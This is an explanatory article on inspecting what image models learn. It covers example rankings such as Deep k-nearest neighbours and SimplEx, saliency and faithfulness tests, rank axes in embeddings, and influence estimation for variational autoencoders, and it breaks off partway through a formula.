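# Inspecting what image models learn: ranked examples, saliency maps and feature visualisation

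## What it means to inspect an image model

An image model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and computes other numbers from it. Those numbers may identify what a photograph shows, or serve as a compressed description for another program to use. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts its weights, often many millions of them, in small steps that lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training images. The trained model more or less works, but nobody can read its weights to find out why, and a high test score doesn't explain it either. Inspecting an image model means finding out what its outputs depend on. People do this with ranked lists of training images, maps of important pixels and synthetic pictures.

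### From pixels to a representation

Most image models begin with an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. That list is the image's *representation*, and the space of all possible lists is the *latent space*. A *unit* is any single number the network computes along the way, and a *latent unit* is one coordinate of the representation. The kind of model determines what comes after the encoder and which loss training lowers.

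In a *classifier*, one more layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For a photograph of a horse, the loss is about 0.1 if the model assigns "horse" a probability of 0.9. If that probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

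Training of this kind needs labelled pictures, and many papers use the same few public collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a database of photographs with tens of thousands of categories, but "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the 1,000-category benchmark from the competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Those categories include 118 breeds of dog, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). dSprites has 737,280 generated pictures of a white square, ellipse or heart, one for every combination of shape, scale, rotation and position, so anyone can look up exactly how two pictures differ (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues,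 2017, *dSprites*).

Labels cost money, and most pictures have none. A *self-supervised* encoder learns without them by training on a *pretext task*, which researchers make out of the unlabelled images themselves. In denoising, for instance, they add noise to a picture, the encoder turns the noisy version into a representation, and a second network, the *decoder*, rebuilds the picture from that representation. The loss is the difference between the rebuilt picture and the clean original. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains that practitioners then usually keep the encoder, drop the decoder, and build the model they actually need on top of the representation.

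*Contrastive training* has no decoder to drop; it pushes the encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar representations to different pictures. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, crop, recolour and blur each of $N$ pictures twice at random, which makes $2N$ copies, and pass every copy through the encoder and then a small extra network to get a vector $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same picture the loss is

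$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is small when copy $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to the other $2(N-1)$ copies. The recolouring matters more than one might expect. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspect that without it an encoder can match the crops by colour and learn little else.

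After training, they discard the small network, freeze the encoder, and use labels to fit a linear classifier to its output to see what the representation contains. The best of these classifiers reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50, a standard network, trained with labels from the start. The representation therefore contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, even though the encoder was trained without labels.

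*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which extends the contrastive idea to images and text. Using 400 million images with accompanying text, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching pairs similar representations and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. CLIP can then classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes. It performed as well as the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images.

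### The variational autoencoder

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, also has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder outputs a distribution over representations rather than a single one. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent unit $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. The model then draws random noise $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, spread one) and computes $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. The decoder rebuilds the image from these values.

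Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, β, to the loss of this model. Their version is a quantity to maximise. With the sign turned round, so that training minimises it, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for the image, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability of the image given the drawn values, according to the decoder. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. In the setting that Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, work with, it comes down to the squared distance between the original pixels and the decoder's pixels, up to constants. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,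 a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, in this case how far the encoder's output lies from a standard normal distribution. For the means and spreads above it has a closed form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A unit adds nothing to this sum if its mean is 0 and its spread is 1, but a unit with those values for every image is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. A unit can carry information about the picture only if its mean differs between images or its spread shrinks, and either change raises the divergence. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the divergence as an upper bound on how much information the representation transmits. β sets how heavily training penalises the divergence. At β = 1 the model is the ordinary VAE. Above 1,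 the penalty is larger and the reconstructions lose fine detail, but Higgins and colleagues hope to gain *disentanglement*, in which each latent unit responds to one factor of variation, such as size or position.

Burgess and colleagues used a simplified model on dSprites to study what a VAE keeps when it can encode only a little information. They passed the true factors behind each picture to a decoder through a noisy channel and slowly increased the channel's capacity. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Its size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes the reconstruction error very large. A tight bottleneck thus favours whatever reduces pixel error most, which need not be what a person would call important in the picture.

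No formula gives the right β in advance. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and they suggest choosing β with a score that needs some labels or by looking at the results. After training, the divergence can also help identify informative latent units, because it splits into one part per unit. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), which extends this family of losses, counts a unit as informative only if its average divergence exceeds a set threshold.

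### Three questions about a horse

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse", and somebody wants to know why. An *example ranking* lists training images in order of a score for how closely the model relates them to the photograph. A *saliency map* is a picture that scores each pixel of the photograph by how much the output depends on it. A *feature visualisation* needs no photograph and shows what pattern a unit inside the network responds to. To make one, a program takes a starting image, such as noise, and adjusts it until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

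*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Its accuracy on horses was excellent, but its saliency map for a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, over a source tag, the line of text that credits the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

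In this case, a saliency map happened to reveal the tag. An example ranking for the same photograph might have included other tagged pictures, some of which looked nothing like this horse, and a feature visualisation of the "horse" output might have contained something like lettering. The methods give different kinds of evidence about the same model, and their results can conflict.

### When there is no label

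Most inspection methods need a single output number to explain. This is easy to choose in a classifier because each output has a name, such as "horse". Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask which inputs matter for either number, or for the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

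An encoder without labels offers no such choice. The ResNet-50 encoder that Chen and colleagues trained turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and none of them has a name. It would be easy to compute a saliency map for the 731st number, but there is no obvious reason to pick that one. Computing a map for every number would leave the reader to make sense of 2,048 maps for a single photograph.

Example rankings have a related difficulty. Many of them score a training image by its effect on the loss for the image under study, and a classifier's loss cannot be computed without the correct label. For VAEs, Kong and Chaudhuri avoid this problem by looking for the training images most responsible for lowering the VAE's own loss on the image, rather than those most responsible for a prediction. This works when the user wants to study the whole model. But practitioners usually keep the encoder and discard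 the decoder, so part of the score describes a network they no longer use. Contrastive losses are harder still, because they are defined on pairs of images, and Crabbé and van der Schaar see no obvious way to extend loss-based rankings to them.

Feature visualisation avoids the problem because it can use any unit as its target. Its drawback is that somebody then has to work out what the resulting picture shows.

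### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to image models. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the errors and perform better, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

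In the horse case, a map that outlined the animal would have been plausible and reassuring, but wrong. The correct map looked broken because it highlighted a corner full of text.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by human-provided labels. For example, the source tag occurs almost only on horse pictures, so a ranking based on the tag alone would return mostly horses and score very well against the class labels.

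The underlying distinction is between correlation and dependence. Tags are correlated with horses in the photographs, whatever model anyone trains on them. A particular model depends on the tag if its output changes when the tag changes and the rest of the picture stays the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for dependence directly. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score fell markedly, and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from car to horse. They also ran the cutting test on a pretrained neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. Its output hardly changed, so it did not depend on the tag even though the same correlation was present in its training data.

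Pasting a tag into an image or cutting it out shows whether the model relies on it, but someone has to notice the tag first. It is harder to establish whether a whole saliency map or ranking is faithful, because there is no record of the model's true reasons to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg would judge faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simpler than the model must go wrong on some inputs, so it is more practical to ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which images. Three kinds of test help answer this.

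Researchers can test an explanation by altering the network, for example by replacing its trained weights with random ones, and computing the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. A change proves less, because the explanation may have been wrong both before and after.

**Changing the image** tests whether a saliency map is right about which pixels matter. If it is, erasing the top-scoring pixels should change the output a lot, and erasing the bottom-scoring ones should barely change it. For encoders, Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how far the representation shifts when they mask the top-scoring pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is doubtful for a neural network. An image with erased pixels is also unlike anything in the training set, and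 the output may change for that reason alone.

**Planting a known cue.** The experimenters add the source tag themselves. They mark the training pictures of one class, train a model, and confirm that its output depends on the mark by adding and removing it. Then they check whether the explanation points to the mark. This is the closest they can get to an answer key, but a method that finds a bright square in a corner may still miss a cue that is faint or spread across the whole picture.

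## Ranking training images by closeness in an encoder's representation

The simplest example rankings sort the training images by how close their representations are to that of the *test image*, the picture somebody wants to understand. Such a ranking needs neither a class label nor a loss, so it also works for contrastive encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply two methods of this kind, both originally built for classifiers, to encoders trained without labels. They had to change very little because the methods already worked on representations.

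### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The first method began as a safeguard, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* to check whether the training data support a classifier's answer. At each layer of the network, their program finds the training images whose numbers are closest to the test image's and checks their labels. If the network answers "panda" and the neighbours at every layer are pandas, the answer has good support. If the neighbours change from pandas in the early layers to school buses in the later ones, the network has probably gone wrong in between, perhaps because an attacker altered the picture. The method's credibility score, which measures this support, stayed below 10% on geometrically distorted pictures and on pictures from classes absent from the training set, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

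Without labels there is no credibility score. Crabbé and van der Schaar also drop the search through the layers and use only the encoder's output. What remains is a weight for each training image $x^n$:

$$w^n(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[n \in \mathrm{KNN}(x)\right] \cdot \kappa\left(f(x^n), f(x)\right).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the test image, and $\mathrm{KNN}(x)$ is the set of the $K$ training images with the closest representations. The bracket equals 1 for those images and 0 for all others. The *kernel* $\kappa$ turns closeness into a weight. In their experiments, Crabbé and van der Schaar set $\kappa$ to one divided by the distance and remove the cut-off at $K$ so that every training image gets a score. Ranking by weight is then the same as ranking by distance.

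### SimplEx

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, had a different user in mind: a doctor who wants to understand a risk model's prediction in terms of patients the doctor knows. Their method, SimplEx, takes a set of reference examples, the *corpus*, and tries to rebuild the test image's representation as a weighted average of the corpus representations. It looks for the weights that leave the smallest error:

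$$w(x) = \underset{\lambda}{\arg\min} \left\| f(x) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda^n f(x^n) \right\|, \qquad \lambda^n \geq 0, \quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda^n = 1.$$

The possible averages fill a region called the *convex hull*. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. If the test image lies inside the hull, some average matches it exactly. If it lies outside, an error remains, which Crabbé and colleagues call the *residual*. A large residual is a warning that the corpus cannot account for the image. A list of nearest neighbours gives no such warning, because some image always ranks first, however far away it is.

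Averages have another advantage when the model is a classifier. Its class scores are weighted sums of the representation, so the score of an average equals the average of the scores. If SimplEx rebuilds a photograph's representation exactly as 0.7 of one training image's and 0.3 of another's, the photograph's "horse" score is 0.7 times the first image's score plus 0.3 times the second's. This does not hold for the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. An encoder trained without labels has no class scores, so the relationship applies only once someone adds a linear classifier.

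The corpus can be any set of examples, including ones the model never saw in training. A high weight describes where an example lies relative to the test image and the rest of the corpus, not whether the model learned something from it.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs just two numbers. The test image lies at (0.7, 0.3), and there are three training images, A, B and C.

| Training image | Distance | One over distance | Inner product | Cosine | SimplEx weight |
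|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (1, 0) | 0.42 | 2.36 | 0.70 | 0.919 | 0.7 |
| B at (0, 1) | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.394 | 0.3 |
| C at (4, 4) | 4.96 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.928 | 0 |

A ranks first by distance, and C is far behind. The *inner product*, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, puts C first, largely because C's numbers are big. The cosine ignores size and compares only direction. C still ranks first, but narrowly, at an angle of 21.8 degrees from the test image, measured at the origin, compared with 23.2 degrees for A.

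All of these orders are valid, but they reflect different kinds of closeness, so the choice matters. Chen and colleagues' contrastive training compares images by cosine similarity after the small extra network. Deep k-nearest neighbours, applied to the same encoder, measures distance before that network, so it ranks images by a kind of closeness that the training never directly optimised.

SimplEx gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, because 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) is exactly (0.7, 0.3). Any share of C would move the average away from that point. Here SimplEx and distance rank the images in the same order, but the two rankings can differ. If we add a training image D at (0.7, 0.8), its distance from the test image is 0.50, about half of B's, but SimplEx gives it no weight because A and B already reproduce the test image's representation exactly.

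The weights may also not be unique, as Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge. If we add another image, E, at (0.8, 0.2), it becomes the nearest of all. The old mixture of A and B, with E's weight at zero, still gives exactly (0.7, 0.3), but so does 0.875 of E plus 0.125 of B. Both mixtures have zero error, so the formula allows either, and E can rank first or tie for last. The program that Crabbé and van der Schaar use starts from equal weights and improves them in small steps, so the mixture it returns depends partly on where it starts and when it stops. With a thousand training images and only a few latent units, any test image inside the hull will usually have many exact mixtures.

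### Turning and stretching the latent space

The numbering of the axes in a latent space is arbitrary. If somebody swapped units 3 and 7 throughout the network, the encoder would be the same for all practical purposes, so any change in the ranking would only reflect how the units were numbered. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that neither method's ranking changes under any *orthogonal transformation* of the latent space, a class that includes rotations, reflections and swaps of axes. These transformations preserve distances, and the two formulas depend on nothing else, provided that the kernel in the first one also depends only on quantities that the transformation preserves. One over the distance is such a kernel. Rankings based on a loss have no equivalent guarantee, because the rest of the network would have to undo the rotation before computing the loss.

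Adding the same vector to every representation also leaves both rankings unchanged, as does multiplying every coordinate by the same positive number.

Stretching a single axis, however, can change the ranking. In the example, A is closer to the test image than D is, at 0.42 against 0.50. Doubling the first coordinate of every representation increases A's distance to 0.67 but leaves D's at 0.50, because D differs from the test image only in the second coordinate. D is then closer than A. The same stretch reverses the cosine order of A and C. The SimplEx weights don't change in this example, because the test image's representation is an exact mixture of the training images' representations, and stretching them all alike preserves that mixture. Where there is a residual, the best mixture can change.

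Closeness depends on the length of each axis in the representation, which training often doesn't fix. The encoder of the MNIST autoencoder in the paper ends with a linear layer, and its decoder begins with one. Doubling one latent unit and halving the decoder's weights on it would therefore leave every reconstructed image exactly the same. Only a very slight penalty on large weights makes training favour one version over the other. Two autoencoders can thus produce identical reconstructions but different neighbours for the same digit.

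### Checking the rankings against class labels

So are the top-ranked images really related to the test image? Crabbé and van der Schaar checked this with labels that the encoders had never received. One encoder came from a denoising autoencoder for MNIST digits and output 4 numbers per image. The other was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, and it output 512. For each encoder, they drew 1,000 training images at random and ranked them for each of 1,000 test images. Then they took the $M$ highest-ranked images and computed the share with the same class as the test image:

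$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[y^{n_m} = y\right],$$

where $y$ is the test image's class and $y^{n_m}$ is the class of the image in place $m$. They did the same for the $M$ lowest-ranked images and repeated the comparison for several values of $M$. Both datasets have ten classes of equal or nearly equal size, so a random order would give a share of about 10% at either end.

With every method, the share was substantially higher at the top than at the bottom. Rankings by closeness usually did better than loss-based rankings. Only rankings by closeness apply to SimCLR, so the two kinds could not be compared on it.

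In July 2023 the journal *ReScience C* published four attempts to reproduce the paper. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, reran the original code after small repairs, including a fix to the arguments of the Deep k-nearest-neighbours function. Their MNIST results matched the originals. On CIFAR-10 their curves had the same shape as the originals, but the shares were consistently higher. They think the most likely cause is that their SimCLR network started from different random weights, but they report no experiment testing this.

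Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, also confirmed the result and extended it to Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes, and AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. On AG News, SimplEx did well at the very top of the ranking, but its share fell quickly as they counted more examples, and it lost ground to the loss-based methods. They don't explain the drop, but a natural guess is that SimplEx gives nearly all its weight to a few examples, which leaves the order of the rest close to arbitrary, much as C and D tied at zero above. Pariza and colleagues recommend Deep k-nearest neighbours for later work because it was fast and among the best performers.

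The remaining two studies are by Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study* and Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*. Papp and colleagues reviewed the code, ran all the experiments and again found that the scores help identify closely related training images.

These reproductions make it unlikely that the original result was due to chance. They are weaker evidence that the check measures the right thing, because at least three of the groups built on the original code and design and would have inherited any flaw in either.

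### Why a faithful ranking could fail

The check on matching classes can reject a ranking that describes the encoder correctly. An encoder might learn to sort photographs by background and ignore everything else, so that its latent space groups blue backgrounds in one region and green ones in another. For a photograph of a horse on grass, Deep k-nearest neighbours would then return a deer, a dog and a frog, all on grass, which accurately reflects what the encoder learned. But if every class had the same mix of backgrounds, the share of matching classes would be about 10% at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and the ranking would fail the check.

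A ranking can also pass this check without containing any information about the encoder. On MNIST, two handwritten sevens often have much of their ink in the same places, so ranking the training images by their raw-pixel similarity to a seven, without running the encoder, could still put many sevens at the top.

A high share may mean that the ranking is good, that the encoder groups images by class, or both, and the check does not distinguish between these cases. Crabbé and van der Schaar partly concede this when they remark that the check also validates their models, since training used no labels. But using the check to validate either the encoder or the ranking requires already trusting the other. For example, if Langezaal and colleagues are right about the cause of the CIFAR-10 deviation, the same ranking method scored higher because it ran on a different encoder.

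In one sense, rankings by closeness don't need the check, because they are computed from the representations themselves and the list of nearest neighbours is accurate whatever the labels. But it is doubtful to infer that the nearest images are important to the model. An encoder processes one image at a time, without retrieving any training images. A training image may be very close to the test image even though removing it from the training set would have changed almost nothing.

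Nor does a list of neighbours reveal what the images have in common. The deer on grass might be there for its four legs. SimplEx, in its original form, goes some way towards an answer. Crabbé and colleagues choose a baseline picture $x^0$, such as a black one, and move in a straight line from it to a corpus image $x^c$, recording how much each pixel $i$ shifts the representation along the way:

$$\mathbf{j}_i^c = (x_i^c - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(x^0 + t\,(x^c - x^0)\right) dt.$$

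They then measure how far each of these shifts moves the representation from the baseline's towards the test image's. Pixels with high scores are the parts of the corpus image that bring it close to the test image. For the deer, they might lie on the grass or the legs. Such a map has the same problems as saliency maps, including the choice of baseline.

A more direct test is to change the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Without using class labels, a researcher can cut out the horse, paste it onto sand, encode the new image and look at its nearest neighbours. If they change from grass pictures to beach pictures, the representation depends on the background.

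### Ordering images along a direction

Neighbours describe the area around one test image. A different kind of ranking runs through the whole latent space and sorts images by a property, for instance from the youngest face to the oldest. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call an encoder *rankable* for a property $A$ if there is a direction $v$, a *rank axis*, such that

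$$A(x_1) \geq A(x_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad v^\top f(x_1) \geq v^\top f(x_2)$$

for every pair of images in a dataset. In words, one projects each representation onto a straight line, and the images come out in the right order. Real encoders never manage this perfectly. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore find the best direction by linear regression on labelled training images and measure how well it orders new ones. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, around 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal.

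They tested seven encoders, among them a ResNet-50, three versions of CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2, on nine datasets. The properties were age, the size of a crowd, three angles of the head, aesthetic quality and how recent a photograph is. Here are some of the correlations, averaged over the encoders:

| Property (dataset) | Untrained encoder, straight axis | Trained encoder, straight axis | Trained encoder, nonlinear fit | Fine-tuned encoder |
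|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Head tilted up or down (Kinect) | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head turned left or right (Kinect) | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head leaning sideways (Kinect) | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetic quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.901 |

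The first column of results, from encoders with random weights, is the control that the class-match check lacks. Its scores are well above zero because even a random network preserves some information about the pixels that a regression can use. A correlation of 0.4 for head tilt would therefore not be evidence of learning. The trained encoders do much better on most properties, and a flexible nonlinear fit adds little, so a straight line in the representation captures most of the available information about order. Turning and leaning heads are the exceptions. DINOv2 reaches 0.804 on left-right turns, while the best CLIP encoder reaches only 0.44.

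Finding a useful axis can be surprisingly cheap. Take one picture from each extreme, say a small child and a very old person, and draw a line between their representations:

$$v = \frac{f(x_{\text{high}}) - f(x_{\text{low}})}{\left\| f(x_{\text{high}}) - f(x_{\text{low}}) \right\|}.$$

On Adience, a collection of faces in eight age groups, two such pictures gave an average correlation of about 0.75, while a regression on equally few labelled pictures gave one close to 0. With CLIP, written descriptions can replace the pictures because text and images share one latent space. The best pair that Sonthalia and colleagues found reached 0.782 on Adience, against 0.917 for the full regression. The gap was wider for ranking photographs by how recent they are, at 0.449 against 0.790.

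It is easy to read too much into the resulting row of faces, young to old, partly because it leaves out every other direction. In the worked example, the axis from B to A sorts the images as B, C, test image, A. C is the test image's nearest neighbour along this axis, although it was by far the most distant image overall.

The label on the axis may also be too narrow. An age axis fitted on UTKFace, another collection of faces, scored 0.81 there but 0.55 on Adience, so part of what it picked up was specific to UTKFace. An axis fitted to aesthetic ratings in one collection had a correlation of 0.49 with crowd size in street photographs from another, compared with 0.45 for aesthetic ratings in a second aesthetics dataset. Someone who saw only the street photographs sorted along this axis might reasonably have called it a crowd axis.

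Even a perfect order would not show that a model uses the property. Suppose a classifier on top of the two-number encoder computes its score as the sum of the two coordinates. The test image, A and B all score 1, so moving along the line from B to A doesn't change the output, even though images line up along it. Similarly, an encoder's representation may contain a person's age while the classifier built on it ignores age. Testing whether the classifier uses age requires shifting the representation along the age axis, or changing the person's apparent age in the photograph, and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

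## Ranking training images by their influence on a variational autoencoder

The direct way to measure how much a training image contributed to a model is to delete the image, retrain from scratch and compare the two models. Kong and Chaudhuri applied this idea to variational autoencoders, looking for the training images that most reduce the loss on a given test image.

Let $\theta$ be the weights after training on all the images, and $\theta^{-n}$ the weights after training on all of them except $x^n$. The *influence* of $x^n$ on a test image $x$ is the difference in loss:

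$$\mathrm{IF}(x^n, x) = \ell(x; \theta^{-n}) - \ell(x; \theta).$$

A training image $x^n$ is a *proponent* of $x$ if its influence is positive, meaning that the loss on $x$ is higher when the model is trained without $x^n$. It is an *opponent* if its influence is negative, meaning that the loss is lower without it. Computing influence exactly for CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 extra training runs, one for each training image, so practical methods estimate it.

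### A model with an exact answer

Some older models are simple enough to need no estimate. A *kernel density estimator* places a small bell-shaped bump $K$ on every training image and averages the bumps to get a probability density, $p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n K(x - x^n)$. The loss is $-\log p(x)$. Deleting $x^n$ removes its bump and leaves an average over the other $N-1$, so the influence is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x^n, x) = \log\frac{N-1}{N} + \log\frac{N\,p(x)}{N\,p(x) - K(x - x^n)}.$$

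Only $K(x - x^n)$ varies from one training image to the next, and it shrinks with distance, so the nearest images are the strongest proponents. Kong and Chaudhuri write at one point that more distant images have more influence, but this is a slip that contradicts their formula and their next sentence.

Suppose five training images have bumps with heights 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 at the test image. The density there is the average height, 0.1. Without the first image, the density drops to 0.1/4 = 0.025, so that image's influence is log 4, or about 1.39. Without the second, the density is still 0.4/4 = 0.1, so its influence is zero. Without one of the distant images, the density rises to 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the influence is about −0.22. Distant images are therefore weak opponents, because including each one lowers the average at the test image.

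In a Gaussian mixture, by contrast, which describes each cluster of images by a centre and a spread, some of the strongest opponents of a test image can come from its own cluster. An image at the edge of the cluster widens the fitted spread, which lowers the density near the centre. A model with few parameters has to change its description of the whole cluster to fit an unusual image, whereas a more flexible model can adjust locally.

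### From retraining to gradient products

Neural networks have no such formula. In 2017 Koh and Liang proposed estimating the influence from the finished network with an *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics. Crabbé and van der Schaar give it as

$$\mathrm{IF}(x^n, x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x; \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x^n; \theta).$$

The *gradient* $\nabla_\theta \ell$ gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes how the loss surface curves. It has one row and one column for every weight, and a VAE can have a million weights, according to a post on the UCSD ML blog, so $H$ can have a trillion entries. The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, and that training has reached the bottom. Kong and Chaudhuri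 tried this method on VAEs and found it inaccurate, possibly because the Hessian calculations were unstable.

They built on TracIn instead, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, designed to avoid the Hessian. TracIn follows the loss on the test image through training and credits each change to the training image that caused it. Suppose that step $t$ uses only $x^n$. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against that image's gradient:

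$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(x^n; \theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. For a small step, the change in the test loss is close to the gradient of the test loss multiplied by the movement of the weights:

$$\ell(x; \theta_t) - \ell(x; \theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(x^n; \theta_t).$$

A step that lowers the loss on $x^n$ also lowers the loss on $x$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The influence of $x^n$ is the sum of these products over every step that used it. In the ideal version, which uses the exact changes in loss, the influences of all the training images add up to the total drop in the test loss during training.

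Real training uses batches of images, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one image per step unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues give each image its share of the batch's gradient. Nor does anyone want to store the weights after every step, so they use $C$ saved copies, or *checkpoints*:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x^n, x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, \nabla \ell(x^n; \theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(x; \theta_c).$$

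On an MNIST classifier, the gradient products for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Using checkpoints gives a rougher approximation. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint, since gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

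TracIn and leave-one-out influence can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one changes very little because the other remains. Leave-one-out influence is therefore close to zero for each copy, while TracIn assigns influence to both for the steps in which training used them. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, and it probably is one for explaining where a model's behaviour came from. Someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a single photograph needs leave-one-out influence.

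### The version for VAEs

A VAE adds a complication, because its encoder outputs a distribution and its loss is an average over all the values $z$ that could be drawn from it. Kong and Chaudhuri draw $m$ values and average the resulting gradients. With $\phi$ for the decoder's weights and $\psi$ for the encoder's, a single draw contributes

$$U = -\nabla_\phi \log p(x|z), \qquad V = \nabla_\psi \log q(z|x) \left(\beta \log \frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} - \log p(x|z)\right),$$

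where $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. $U$ is the ordinary gradient of the reconstruction error. $V$ multiplies the loss for this draw by the direction that would make the draw more likely, so a descent step makes costly draws rarer. Writing $\bar U_c$ and $\bar V_c$ for the averages over the draws at checkpoint $c$, the score is

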